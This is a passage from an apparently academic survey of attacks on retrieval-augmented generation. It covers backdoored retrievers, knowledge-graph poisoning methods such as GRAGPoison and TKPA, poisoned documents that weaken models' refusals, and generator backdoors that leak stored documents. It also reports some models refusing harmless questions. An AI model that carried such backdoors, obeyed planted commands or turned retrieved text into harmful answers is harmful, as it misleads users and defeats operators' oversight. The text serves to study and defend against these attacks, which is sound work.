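Someone who supplies a checkpoint has a great advantage over someone who can only contaminate training data. The attack by Long and colleagues succeeded on 3.5% of questions with one choice of training negatives and 59.9% of the same questions with another, and the victim made that choice. A supplier chooses the negatives, sets λ, and can test the backdoor before releasing the file. But the supplier has to get the victim to install it.

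Training a retriever is expensive, so many developers download one from a platform such as Hugging Face. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who exploits this by downloading a popular retriever, editing it and republishing it. They also describe two other attackers: one who compromises a model's update process, and a company that edits the retriever in its own shopping service to promote certain products. The company's users have no control over which retriever they rely on.

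Liu and colleagues cite 4,463 public RAG projects on GitHub in June 2026 as evidence that the danger is realistic. That figure measures the popularity of such software, not how often operators install a retriever from a publisher they know nothing about. Downloading the original weights from a well-known company avoids the republished copy, but not a compromise at the company itself. The CAREAttack results show that later fine-tuning is no safeguard, and checks on the weights also have limits.

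### Poisoning in training with an effect at retrieval

All seven attacks alter the retriever's weights before the victim's search returns the wrong documents. If the alteration comes through training data, it is training-stage poisoning, even though it targets the retriever and the generator's training was clean. If it comes in a downloaded checkpoint, it is also a supply-chain attack. Zhou and colleagues group such attacks with BadRAG and AgentPoison, which leave the retriever's weights unchanged, because the wrong documents appear only when a user asks a question.

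Xu, Hua and Xiao would distinguish attacks by what activates them and how they select documents, not by whether the attacker poisoned, fine-tuned or edited the retriever. This is a sensible way to compare what backdoored retrievers do, since an edited encoder and a fine-tuned one can return the same document for the same question. Liu and colleagues stress another difference, whether the malicious behaviour is stored in documents or in the retriever's parameters.

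An operator investigating a wrong answer needs the distinction that Liu and colleagues draw. A scheme with a single "retrieval stage" would lead the operator to inspect the documents and restrict who can add them. Neither measure would help against the attack in *Backdoor in the Loop*, because every document is genuine and the attacker never had access to the document store. Such a scheme therefore has to record separately where the attacker gained access and where the damage appeared.

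Even then, most of these attacks tamper with both the retriever and the corpus, and fixing only one may leave much of the damage. The CAREAttack experiments suggest that if an operator restored the original retriever but overlooked the planted passages, LLaMA-7B would still give the attacker's answer to roughly 62% of the target questions from Natural Questions.

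## Poisoning the knowledge graphs used in graph-based retrieval

In graph-based RAG, a language model turns the documents into a knowledge graph of entities (people, places, organisations) and the relations between them, and the system retrieves from that graph. This helps with questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. It also gives false text another way to affect the answer, because the language model can turn anything it reads while building the graph into an entity, a relation or a sentence in a summary.

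### From documents to a graph

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, describe the steps in GraphRAG, Microsoft's program for this kind of retrieval. Software cuts the documents into chunks c₁ to c_m, as in plain RAG. A language model then reads each chunk and lists the relations it finds as triples, such as (Leisure Team, manages, Mill House). Each chunk yields a small graph:

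G_i = f_extract(c_i)

The program merges these into one graph, G = G₁ ∪ … ∪ G_m. If two chunks mention the same entity, it should become a single node that keeps the links from both. An algorithm then divides the graph into communities, which are groups of closely linked entities, and a language model writes a summary of each community. When a question q arrives, the program retrieves the relevant summaries S_rel, and the generator answers from them:

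Answer = LLM(q, S_rel)

The generator may therefore never see the original sentences. LightRAG, an open-source alternative, keeps the text chunks and stores a short description of every entity and relation. Its hybrid mode retrieves both. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) ran LightRAG on two volumes of official guidance on UK building regulations. The run produced 850 chunks, 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations, more than anyone would check by hand.

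A false sentence can gain or lose influence at each step. During extraction, the language model may turn it into a relation, overlook it or attach it to the wrong entity. The model may also discard text that an attacker added to aid retrieval, such as the copy of the question in a PoisonedRAG text, because the question states no fact that could become a relation. Merging then puts a false relation on the same node as the true ones, where questions on other subjects can reach it. The summary may repeat the claim, mention it as one version among several or leave it out. A claim from one chunk is more likely to disappear if many other chunks contradict it.

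### One false link among five entities

Suppose the town's website switches to graph-based RAG, and part of its graph has five entities: the library, a reading club, a building called Mill House, the council's Leisure Team and its Parks Team. Separate documents supply three true relations:

- The library occupies Mill House.
- The reading club meets in Mill House.
- The Leisure Team manages Mill House.

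Somebody then adds a page with the sentence "The Parks Team took over Mill House in June." The language model extracts a fourth relation, (Parks Team, manages, Mill House). The table shows what happens if the generator treats this relation as true.

| Question | Path through the graph | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages Mill House? | Mill House → team | Leisure Team | Parks Team |
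| Whom do I tell about a leak in the library? | Library → Mill House → team | Leisure Team | Parks Team |
| Who can unlock the room for the reading club? | Reading club → Mill House → team | Leisure Team | Parks Team |
| Where does the reading club meet? | Reading club → Mill House | Mill House | Mill House |

Three answers change because they all depend on the link between Mill House and the team that manages it. The false sentence mentions neither the library nor the reading club, so a plain retriever might rank it too low to affect the second and third answers. An attacker using PoisonedRAG with its usual five texts per question would plant fifteen texts to cover all three.

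The true relation is still in the graph, however. If several documents name the Leisure Team, the summary may keep that relation and drop the false one. The words "took over in June" help the attacker because they allow the generator to accept both relations and treat the true one as out of date. The poisoned sentence also fails if the language model records the building under a slightly different name and creates a new node that no path from the library reaches.

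### GRAGPoison and the links that questions share

*GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) introduces GRAGPoison, an attack that exploits shared links like the one in the example. The attacker can add documents but does not need to see the graph or the models' weights. Given a list of target questions, the attacker looks for relations that several of them depend on and writes text asserting a competing relation. The attacker also adds supporting relations to make the false one look well connected, and a cover story to explain why it differs from the true one.

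According to Yingyan He's summary of the experiments, the most influential part of the cover story was the claim that the false relation is more recent. The summary reports a success rate of 89.2% in a test without defences. PoisonedRAG did worse than GRAGPoison on graph-based systems.

Because several questions share each false relation, the attack could need less text per question than PoisonedRAG. But the supporting relations and the cover story also add text, so the attacker saves text only if enough target questions depend on the same relation.

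*KEPo* (2026) relies even more on recency. It presents the false fact as the latest in a sequence of events, so the graph appears to record a change rather than a contradiction. The paper also reports that attacks designed for plain RAG do poorly on graph-based systems, even though its tests gave PoisonedRAG five planted texts per target and every other method one. To save money, the researchers used Nano-GraphRAG, a simplified version of Microsoft's program, which selects community summaries by top-k ranking. The full program combines summaries differently, so its results could differ.

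Yingyan He tested a similar false story on the building regulations by inserting fabricated notices of a 2026 amendment. The test covered only three cases, but all 18 answers repeated the false value and presented the amendment as replacing the original rule. In one case the system attributed the correct width of an escape stair, 800 mm, to the 2019 text, then gave 900 mm as the current requirement. The scoring marked many of these answers as correct because they contained the true value, although a builder would have followed the false one. Attack success rates that require the true value to be absent from the answer therefore understate how well this kind of attack works.

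### Changing a few words in existing texts

GRAGPoison adds text, whereas Wen and colleagues assume an attacker who can edit a small part of a trusted source, such as a Wikipedia article, before the operator builds the graph. Their TKPA attack changes the answers to chosen questions, and their UKPA attack damages the whole graph.

TKPA begins by choosing an entity from the target question and looking for the community in which a change to that entity would have the most effect. It gives each community a vulnerability score:

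V = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + T)

D is the number of links the entity has within the community. C is its betweenness centrality, which measures how often the shortest route between two other entities passes through it. T is the length of the community's summary. The score is high for a well-connected entity in a community with a short summary, where one changed fact makes up more of the text. In the town's original graph, Mill House has high centrality because every route between the library, the reading club and the Leisure Team passes through it.

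The attacker then collects the chunks that mention the entity or its immediate neighbours and ranks them by their position in the graph, their similarity to the question and their emotional tone. A language model rewrites the highest-ranked chunks. Ranking by all three signals gave a success rate of 91.2%, compared with 65.3% for graph position alone and less for either of the other two alone. Rewriting one chunk gave 55.8%, two gave 81.3% and three gave 91.2%.

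The tests of TKPA used one book and two Wikipedia articles, with 20 to 30 questions for each text, and a language model judged the answers.

| Source text | Average words changed | TKPA success rate | PoisonedRAG success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Little Prince* | 155 | 93.1% | 71.5% |
| Financial crisis of 2007–2008 | 325 | 89.5% | 68.9% |
| Japanese asset price bubble | 334 | 91.2% | 70.8% |

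The 48-word change that the paper's summary cites alongside the 93.1% success rate was the smallest edit to *The Little Prince*, and the average was about three times that. By the paper's count, the average edit to each text was still below 1% of the text.

It is less clear what the attacker has to know. Wen and colleagues say that the attacker cannot see the finished graph, but computing the vulnerability score requires the graph's communities and summaries. The attacker could build a substitute graph from the same public text, but a language model may not extract exactly the same relations twice. If the two graphs differ, the success rate could be lower.

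UKPA's attacker needs less knowledge, only that the operator builds some graph from the text. The attack exploits the way language models track references. Suppose a page on the town's website reads, "Mill House opened in 1902. The Leisure Team manages it." If an editor changes "it" to "the old building", a human reader will still understand, but the extracting model may create a separate entity called "old building". If it does, Mill House loses its link to the Leisure Team, and the graph no longer contains a path to an answer for the first three questions in the example, although every sentence on the page is true.

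UKPA chooses its edits by having a language model write several versions of a passage and extract a small graph from each. It favours versions whose entities and relations differ most from the original's. Changing 60 words in the Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War reduced the number of nodes in the graph built by Microsoft's program only slightly, from 347 to 327, but just 56% of the original nodes and 28% of the original relations survived. In LightRAG, 14% of the original relations survived.

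These figures probably overstate the damage from the edits. Extraction can vary from run to run, and Wen and colleagues do not report how many relations survive when the same program processes the unchanged text twice. Their accuracy results have a better control, an attack that only swapped words for synonyms. UKPA lowered the share of correct answers from 95% to 50% with Microsoft's program and from 90% to 45% with LightRAG, while the synonym attack lowered it to 85% with both. With 20 to 30 questions per text, one answer changes accuracy by three to five points, so a chance difference of an answer or two would not explain a 45-point fall.

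Editing a trusted page may be harder for an outsider than adding a new one, but the edited text inherits the page's reputation. The edits are also hard to spot. A perplexity filter and a detector based on a language model both missed most of them.

### Does a graph make poisoning harder?

*GraphRAG under Fire* claims that graph-based RAG resists simple poisoning but that the graph's shared structure lets one false statement affect more answers, and it calls this a paradox. Both claims can be true, because a text that states no clear relation may have little effect on the graph, while a text written so that the system extracts a false relation can change every answer that uses that relation.

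The evidence that graph-based retrieval resists poisoning is mixed. Without any adaptation to graphs, PoisonedRAG succeeded on about 70% of questions in tests by Wen and colleagues. That is still a serious problem, though the rate was above 90% in Zou and colleagues' original tests on plain RAG. The two studies used different questions and models, so the graph may not explain the whole difference. Wen and colleagues' graphs were also small, each built from a single book or article, so a planted text had little genuine material to compete with.

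Yingyan He compared a text attack and a graph attack on the same LightRAG system, with the same 150 questions and scoring, and up to five planted passages per question. The 2026 model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote the answers. The text attack followed PoisonedRAG. The graph attack followed GRAGPoison in asserting false relations about entities that appear in several parts of the regulations. An attack succeeded if the answer contained the attacker's value and none of the required true values, and was not a refusal.

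The text attack succeeded on 33 questions and the graph attack on 22. The thesis had predicted the opposite, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of planned tests. Both attacks removed the correct value more often than they replaced it. The correct value was missing from about 60% of answers under the text attack and about half under the graph attack.

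This comparison shows that an attacker can poison a graph-based system with a method designed for plain RAG, and may do better that way than with a simplified graph attack. It does not show that the original GRAGPoison is weaker than PoisonedRAG, because Yingyan He's version left out the claim of recency, the most influential part of the original cover story, to isolate the effect of the graph.

The thesis also tested whether shared links helped the graph attack. Among 60 questions whose attacked entity was shared with another target, the text attack succeeded on 11 and the graph attack on 9. Among 83 other questions, the counts were 20 and 13. The graph attack came closer to matching the text attack where entities were shared, as the theory of wider reach predicts, but the numbers are too small to be conclusive.

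A further run searched only the text chunks, with the graph turned off. On 75 targeted questions, the text attack lowered accuracy among answered questions from 91.5% to 70.7%, so the attack does not depend on the graph. This run differed too much from the others to show whether the graph had offered any protection.

Some of the resistance may come from the generator rather than the graph's structure. Yingyan He cites a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues in which the system retrieved false relations for most of the attacked questions, but the generator adopted them in only about half of those cases.

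The structure of a graph gives a convincing reason to expect poisoning to reach more questions, since every question that crosses a false link is exposed to it. The size of this advantage is uncertain and depends on how many of the attacker's target questions share a link. The case that graphs resist poisoning is weaker, because it holds mainly for attackers who do not adapt their text to the graph, and even they often succeed.

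### False content without its source

In plain RAG, each chunk can carry a label naming its source document, but a graph can lose this information. LightRAG merges material from several documents into one description of an entity or relation, and in the version Yingyan He tested, these descriptions did not record their sources.

The thesis shows the effect with a genuine amendment to the fire safety rules. The amendment was in the index but missing from a list of approved documents, so a filter withheld its text chunks from the generator. The system still correctly answered 17 of 20 questions that depended on the amendment, compared with 3 when the amendment was not in the index. For 14 of the 16 questions that allowed a check, the amendment's wording had reached the generator through the graph's descriptions of entities and relations. False claims also reached the generator through these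 descriptions in both of the poisoned questions for which the thesis recorded the generator's full input. An operator who screens documents therefore needs to do so before building the graph.

Other attackers modify the graph directly instead of through documents. The attacker in *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) alters the graph's auxiliary structures after the operator has built it. These structures hold extra information that the system precomputes to add context, speed up retrieval and guide its path from node to node. Altering them changes how the system moves through the graph but leaves its facts intact. The attacker needs write access to the finished graph and a representative set of users' questions, which is much more than the ability to publish a web page.

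An agent that stores its memories as a graph may give an outsider an easier way to attack it. *ShadowMerge* (2026) studies attackers who cannot add documents or edit the graph, and can only cause the agent to record ordinary memories. The paper adapts GRAGPoison to these limits, using one memory to state the false relation and up to three to support it. To influence the agent, the false relation must merge with the intended part of the graph, compete with the true relation of the same kind and survive retrieval. The adapted attack does nothing to ensure that it meets these conditions.

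### Owners who poison their own graphs

A company's knowledge graph can be expensive to build and worth stealing. Encrypting all of it would slow down the company's own service, since the system would have to decrypt large parts of the graph for every question. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) proposes AURA, in which the owner adds plausible false facts to the graph so that a thief who copies it and runs a private RAG system on it will get misleading answers. The owner's system has to be able to distinguish the false facts from the true ones to answer correctly.

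Tools that look for anomalies in the graph's structure or meaning detected fewer than 4.1% of AURA's false facts. This helps an owner frustrate a thief, but it also suggests that an operator could struggle to find an attacker's false relations with such tools. However, the owner has an advantage over most attackers because the owner can see the whole graph and choose false facts that fit into it.

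## Poisoned documents and the model's safety training

Most of the planted documents described so far lead a system to say something false. Developers don't train models to refuse questions about library hours, so refusals don't stop those attacks. Other attackers want an answer that the developer trained the model to withhold, such as instructions for a crime. A model that refuses such a request without retrieved text may answer it when retrieved text is in the context.

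### False answers, policy-breaking answers and obeyed instructions

On the town's website, a false answer would be that the library closes at noon on Saturdays. A policy-breaking answer would tell a resident how to break into a neighbour's house. A generator that obeys an instruction in a planted text might end every answer with an advertisement for a taxi firm.

Developers use safety training to prevent answers that break policy. This training does little to stop a poisoned document from making the model give the wrong hours for a library, because both the question and the false answer look harmless. To defend against commands planted in documents, developers separately train models to rank instructions by their source. A planted command can also lead to an answer that breaks policy, as when Phantom's command makes the model threaten the user.

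Papers often merge these outcomes. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability and safety separately, but then lists misinformation, inappropriate responses and dangerous suggestions together as safety failures. *Glue pizza and eat rocks* (Zhao, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) uses "harmful output" for anything incorrect, misleading or harmful. Its title refers to a Google search answer, based on a prank Reddit post, that recommended non-toxic glue to make cheese stick to pizza. The question was innocent, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests had no reason to refuse it.

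### Early attacks on refusals

In *Pandora*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT to which a user can add instructions and documents. They built four, one each for adult, abusive, privacy-violating and illegal content, and uploaded documents containing prohibited material. They asked each one ten questions over several rounds and read every answer, counting only relevant and detailed ones as successes. The average success rate was 64.3% with GPT-3.5 and 34.8% with GPT-4. When they asked ChatGPT the same questions directly, the rates were 3.0% and 1.0%.

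The documents account for only part of this difference, because Deng and colleagues also instructed the custom GPTs to search the files for every question and expand on the results. Someone who can only add a document to another person's system has much less control.

In *Poisoned LangChain*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar attack on six models, five of them from Chinese companies. They built the system with LangChain, a popular framework for RAG, and filled its store with disguised harmful material tied to keywords that might appear in everyday questions. The table gives the average success rates.

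| Type of content | Direct request | With the poisoned store |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous behaviour | 15.4% | 88.6% |
| Misuse of chemicals | 12.3% | 79.0% |
| Illegal discrimination | 6.0% | 82.7% |

The rates behind these averages vary widely between models. Llama-2-7B answered 57.1% of the direct requests about chemicals, and the poisoned store raised that rate only to 67.2%. With Xinghuo-3.5, a commercial model, the rate rose from zero to 90.1%. Wang and colleagues suspect that weaker models could not decipher the disguised text. They also acknowledge that their attack requires the model to work with a malicious store, and they leave remotely poisoning a benign one to future work.

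Zhao and colleagues' attack, LIAR, requires access closer to what an outsider could have. The attacker can add documents and knows the retriever's weights, but does not know the users' questions, the store's contents or the generator's weights. Each planted document contains a section optimised for retrieval, a harmful request and a section optimised to make the generator comply. Optimising the first and last sections at once failed, so the method alternates between them.

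Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. On Natural Questions, the full attack succeeded 76.5% of the time, but without the retrieval section it succeeded only 1.4% of the time. Without what they call the jailbreak prompt, the retriever still returned the planted documents 91.5% of the time, but the attack never succeeded. In this test, getting a harmful document into the context was not enough to overcome the model's safety training.

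LIAR's success also varied widely when Zhao and colleagues tried it on generators they had not used to prepare the documents. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 58.5% of the time with Vicuna-13B, 29.4% with GPT-3.5, 16.7% with GPT-4 and 2.9% with Claude 3 Haiku. The Pandora, Poisoned-LangChain and LIAR experiments all used models from 2024 or earlier, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on the models that companies offer in 2026.

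### Harmless documents can also weaken refusals

All three attacks used documents written to cause harm. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether ordinary documents could also weaken refusals. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without retrieval and then with five paragraphs per question from an unpoisoned store of English Wikipedia text. They used an automatic judge, Llama Guard 2, to classify each answer as safe or unsafe.

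Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from seven to all 16.

An and colleagues also found that for 94.7% of the questions, none of the five retrieved paragraphs was unsafe. The table shows the share of unsafe answers from some of the models.

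| Model | No documents | Only safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents made unsafe answers much more likely, but they were so rare that 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came when the retrieved documents were safe. However, the last two columns cover different questions, because the question determines which documents the retriever returns. Most of the unsafe documents were about malware, and models may refuse questions about malware more or less often than other questions.

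Gemma-7B's low rates are a misleading sign of safety because they resulted partly from its poor use of retrieved text. It also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, often responding that the documents contained nothing relevant.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers based on safe documents and found that models sometimes used harmless information for harmful purposes. One model turned a text about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, the models added harmful details from their own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents.

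### Why refusals weaken

An and colleagues suspect that safety training mostly teaches models to refuse harmful requests that come without documents. In RAG, the model has the different task of combining information from several texts, and it may treat relevant documents as a sign that the topic is acceptable. This would explain why even one retrieved paragraph could change a model's behaviour, but the evidence is indirect. A direct test would be to train a model to refuse harmful requests that come with documents and then measure whether the problem shrinks. An and colleagues recommend such training but did not try it.

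The length of the context could also matter, since several studies have found that models answer harmful questions more often when the context is long. An and colleagues saw unsafe answers increase with the number of documents, but each extra document added relevant text as well as length, so the increase may be due to length, content or both.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five open models 346 harmful questions that Wikipedia answers. They gave the models documents directly, so the quality of the retriever did not affect the results. The documents either contained the answer, covered the same topic without the answer, or were unrelated to the question. The table shows the share of questions for which each model produced the harmful answer the researchers had on record.

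| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three automatic judges assess harm, and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two judged it harmful. These rates were lower than those in the table. The judges passed some accurate answers that probably should have counted as harmful, typically about historical events or nonviolent crimes. In other accurate answers that they passed, the model had added that the information was for educational purposes only. Every model was again least safe when the documents contained the answer and safest when they were unrelated, so extra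 text alone does not make these models give harmful answers.

But this does not prove that their refusals were as strong as before. With unrelated documents, models often declined because they could not find the information, not because the request was dangerous. Without documents, Phi-4 refused a question about causing fatal car accidents as inappropriate, but when given texts about gardening, it said only that they did not mention the subject. A model that refuses because the information is missing might comply if someone planted it.

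The column for documents that include the answer is therefore the closest to a poisoned store, although all the text came from Wikipedia. Part of the increase occurred because the documents supplied answers the model did not know. A comparison with harmless questions gives a rough idea of how much refusals still helped. When the documents contained the answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 87.8% of harmless questions correctly but only 41.3% of harmful ones. For Ministral-3-8B, the figures were 84.4% and 90.7%, so its safety training made no visible difference.

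Documents on the same topic had mixed effects. Three models gave about as many unsafe answers as they did without documents, or fewer. Phi-4 gave slightly more, and Qwen-2.5-7B gave clearly more. In one case, without documents, Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent. Given related documents, it responded that they lacked the information but then listed steps anyway. Given unrelated documents, it responded only that the information was missing. This suggests that relevant text can draw out harmful information that a model already contains, but the effect depends on the model.

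Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*. They compared models alone with agents that searched Wikipedia or the web, and found that the agents refused less often, largely regardless of how much they retrieved or how accurately. GPT-4o-mini, for example, refused 96% of one set of harmful requests without retrieval and 85% with Wikipedia. But RAG-Safety-Bench is the better test of whether the content of the documents matters, because it also tested irrelevant documents, while these agents searched for material relevant to the request.

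Another possible cause is the instruction to rely on the documents. An and colleagues compared an instruction that limited models to the documents with one that also let them use their own knowledge. The share of unsafe answers was nearly the same, so the restriction seems to matter little. But both instructions asked the model to answer from the documents, and the tests without retrieval used a different instruction.

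Yu and colleagues added prompts telling the models to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check the answer afterwards. They conclude that such prompts fail to prevent the decline in safety, but the refusal rates they report differ between models. On the same set of harmful requests, the prompts raised LLaMA's refusal rate with Wikipedia retrieval from 86% to 97%, almost its rate without retrieval, while GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 85% to 76%.

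Retrieved records of past actions may have a stronger effect than ordinary text because they show an agent what to do. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that responded safely until they retrieved harmless records of earlier tasks. For instance, a record of lighting something may be harmless in its original setting but dangerous to follow in a home.

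Measurements of harm also depend on the judge. The three judges in RAG-Safety-Bench agreed only moderately. For questions about fraud, Llama Guard 3 marked 14.8% of the answers as unsafe, while ShieldGemma marked 0.2%. An and colleagues used one judge to assess the models' answers, so their exact percentages are less certain than the general increase.

The tests by An and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier. RAG-Safety-Bench is from September 2026, but the models it tests are small and open, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

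### Training models to rank instructions by source

There is newer evidence on obeyed instructions. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how OpenAI trains models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", an idea that Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024. The system message, from the model's provider, comes first, followed by the developer, the user and finally the output of tools such as search engines. If B is the set of responses still allowed and C is the set that the next source's instructions permit, the model should apply this rule:

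B becomes B ∩ C if the two sets overlap; otherwise B stays the same.

Suppose the town's developer tells the model never to reveal staff telephone numbers, and a retrieved text contains an instruction to print them. The model cannot follow both instructions, so it should ignore the retrieved text.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks of this kind, while a second model wrote messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. A program graded every response. Some tasks penalised needless refusals, so the model could not score well by refusing everything.

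After training, the average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attempt in eight still succeeded. The trained model also reached the top of an internal test of prompt injection against agents, but that test used a fixed set of attacks. The training had a small drawback, as the model's answers won 66% of comparisons with those of an older model, o1, down from 71%.

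Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system message included a safety policy. That result concerns users' unsafe requests, so it does not show whether the model would still refuse if a retrieved document contained the answer.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can give too much weight to a lower-ranked request even when a higher-ranked instruction forbids it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) warns against using its own training method as the only defence. Its models refused some harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and the researchers did not test attacks designed to defeat the method. According to *IH-Benchmark* (2026), an earlier test called IHEval uses tool outputs written in advance, so the model never chooses or runs a tool itself.

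The ranking can protect a RAG system only if the model can distinguish retrieved text from other text. An and colleagues used a template that joined the instruction, documents and question into a single input. If a developer sends this input as the user's message, a command planted in a document may have the same rank as the user's question.

Even when the sources are correctly separated, the rule only settles conflicts between instructions. Taken literally, it would let a planted text add the taxi advertisement to the town's answers, because no higher-ranked instruction forbids advertisements. The ranking also gives the model no reason to reject text P, which contains no instruction.

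## Telling retrieval poisoning from backdoors and prompt injection

If the town's website tells a resident that the library closes at noon, several attacks could be responsible. Somebody may have planted a false text, tampered with the encoder, altered the generator, or hidden a command in a page that the system read. The resident sees the same wrong answer in each case, but the operator has to repair something different. Four questions help to sort the cases:

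1. Did the weights of any model change?
2. Does the effect depend on a trigger that the attacker chose?
3. Does the planted text assert something or command something?
4. Does the text stay in a store that other users' questions reach?

A target question does not count as a trigger here.

Indirect prompt injection differs from false information in that it gives the model a command rather than asserting something. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, a paper about compromising real applications built on language models. The instruction reaches the prompt through outside content, so the person who asked the question may have done nothing unusual. The term applies even if that content isn't kept in a store, so whether it persists is a separate question.

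### Two backdoors in the generator

An attacker can also train the generator to respond to a trigger in retrieved text. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes one such attack, part of a group called BALD, on language models that drive cars or control household robots. The attacker fine-tunes a model to make a dangerous decision when a retrieved example contains a rare word, then publishes the model for others to download. The attacker also adds a text containing that word to the retrieval store.

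The planted text describes a particular traffic scene, so the retriever returns it when the car meets a similar one. The trigger word in the text then activates the generator's backdoor. PoisonedRAG needs one text that both matches the question and misleads the generator, whereas the BALD text only has to match the scene and contain the trigger word, and it can be accurate in every detail. In models fine-tuned without the backdoor, the trigger word changed accuracy by at most four percentage points, so the text does little harm by itself.

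In a highway simulator, the planted text described a red Mazda CX-5 with its hazard lights on, and the attack succeeded 95.2% to 100% of the time with three models. On nuScenes, a driving dataset, the text described a grey rubbish bin, and the attack succeeded only 35.5% of the time overall. It succeeded every time the retriever returned the text, so the overall rate was the same for all three models. Jiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the scenes, since a rubbish bin is much less distinctive than a particular car.

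In *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) assume that the retriever and the store are both clean. To steal the documents in the store, the attacker slips a small number of examples into the generator's fine-tuning data. Each example's input contains several documents, a question and a trigger word, and its target output is a copy of the documents. Once an operator installs the model, the attacker adds the trigger word to an ordinary question and receives the documents that the system retrieved.

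With 5% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the attack extracted at least one of the top three documents for 81.6% of questions with Llama 3.1 8B, 96.7% with Qwen2.5-7B and 94.1% with Gemma-2B, averaged over four sets of medical questions. Llama's average was lower because of one set, where the rate was 30.6%, compared with above 98% on the other three. A second version of the attack taught Gemma to paraphrase the documents, which makes the leak harder to notice, and it succeeded 63.6% of the time.

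An operator would probably not discover the backdoor by testing accuracy. On one set of questions, the poisoned Llama model answered 54.4% correctly and a clean one 52.8%.

### Eight cases

The table applies the four questions to these two attacks and six others. The backdoored retriever in the table is the kind described in *Backdoor in the Loop*, which needs no planted text.

| Case | Weights changed? | Chosen trigger? | Planted text | In a store that others' questions reach? | Label |
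|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False encyclopedia passage | No | No | Asserts | Yes | Corpus poisoning |
| Document that matches only triggered questions | No | Yes | Commands in Phantom, asserts in some BadRAG attacks | Yes | Corpus poisoning with a trigger; Phantom is also indirect prompt injection |
| Backdoored retriever over a clean store | Yes, the retriever's | Yes | None | No, the effect is in the weights | Backdoor |
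| Generator that reacts to marked text (BALD) | Yes, the generator's | Yes, in the retrieved text | Asserts, truthfully | Yes | Backdoor, with an altered store |
| Generator that leaks documents (Peng and colleagues) | Yes, the generator's | Yes, in the question | None | No, the effect is in the weights | Backdoor from training-data poisoning |
| Web page with hidden instructions, read once | No | No | Commands | No | Indirect prompt injection |
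| The same page, saved to an index | No | No | Commands | Yes | Indirect prompt injection and corpus poisoning |
| False record in an agent's memory | No | Not necessarily | Asserts | Only if users share the memory | Corpus poisoning of a memory |

Suppose a resident asks about a taxi firm, and the town's assistant opens the firm's page, which contains a hidden instruction to recommend that firm for every journey. The instruction affects only that conversation if the assistant then discards the page, but if the assistant saves the page to the town's index, the instruction can affect anyone whose question retrieves it.

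However, saving the page also makes the attack harder, because the command then has to rank among the top k results for somebody's question, which isn't necessary when the assistant opens the page directly.

How far a false memory spreads depends on how the agent keeps its records. If it keeps a separate memory for each resident, a false record may repeatedly mislead one person without affecting anyone else.

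Some planted texts are hard to sort into assertions and commands. The AgentPoison records give an agent examples of harmful actions to imitate, but contain no claims or orders. BadRAG's passages about private context contain a claim, yet the model refuses, as if ordered to. Tran and colleagues instead classify planted texts by function, as misleading evidence, context tied to a trigger, or carriers for instructions. The BALD text, which is accurate and contains no orders, fits naturally into that scheme.

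### How claims and commands behave in tests

Zou and colleagues distinguish PoisonedRAG from prompt injection because prompt injection does not take the retriever into account, and because it relies on instructions whereas PoisonedRAG relies on false knowledge. The first reason is weak because an attacker can write a command so that the retriever finds it. Zou and colleagues did this to make their comparison fair, planting commands that contained the target question and the answer to give.

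They measured retrieval by F1, which combines precision (the share of retrieved texts that are planted) and recall (the share of planted texts that the system retrieves):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

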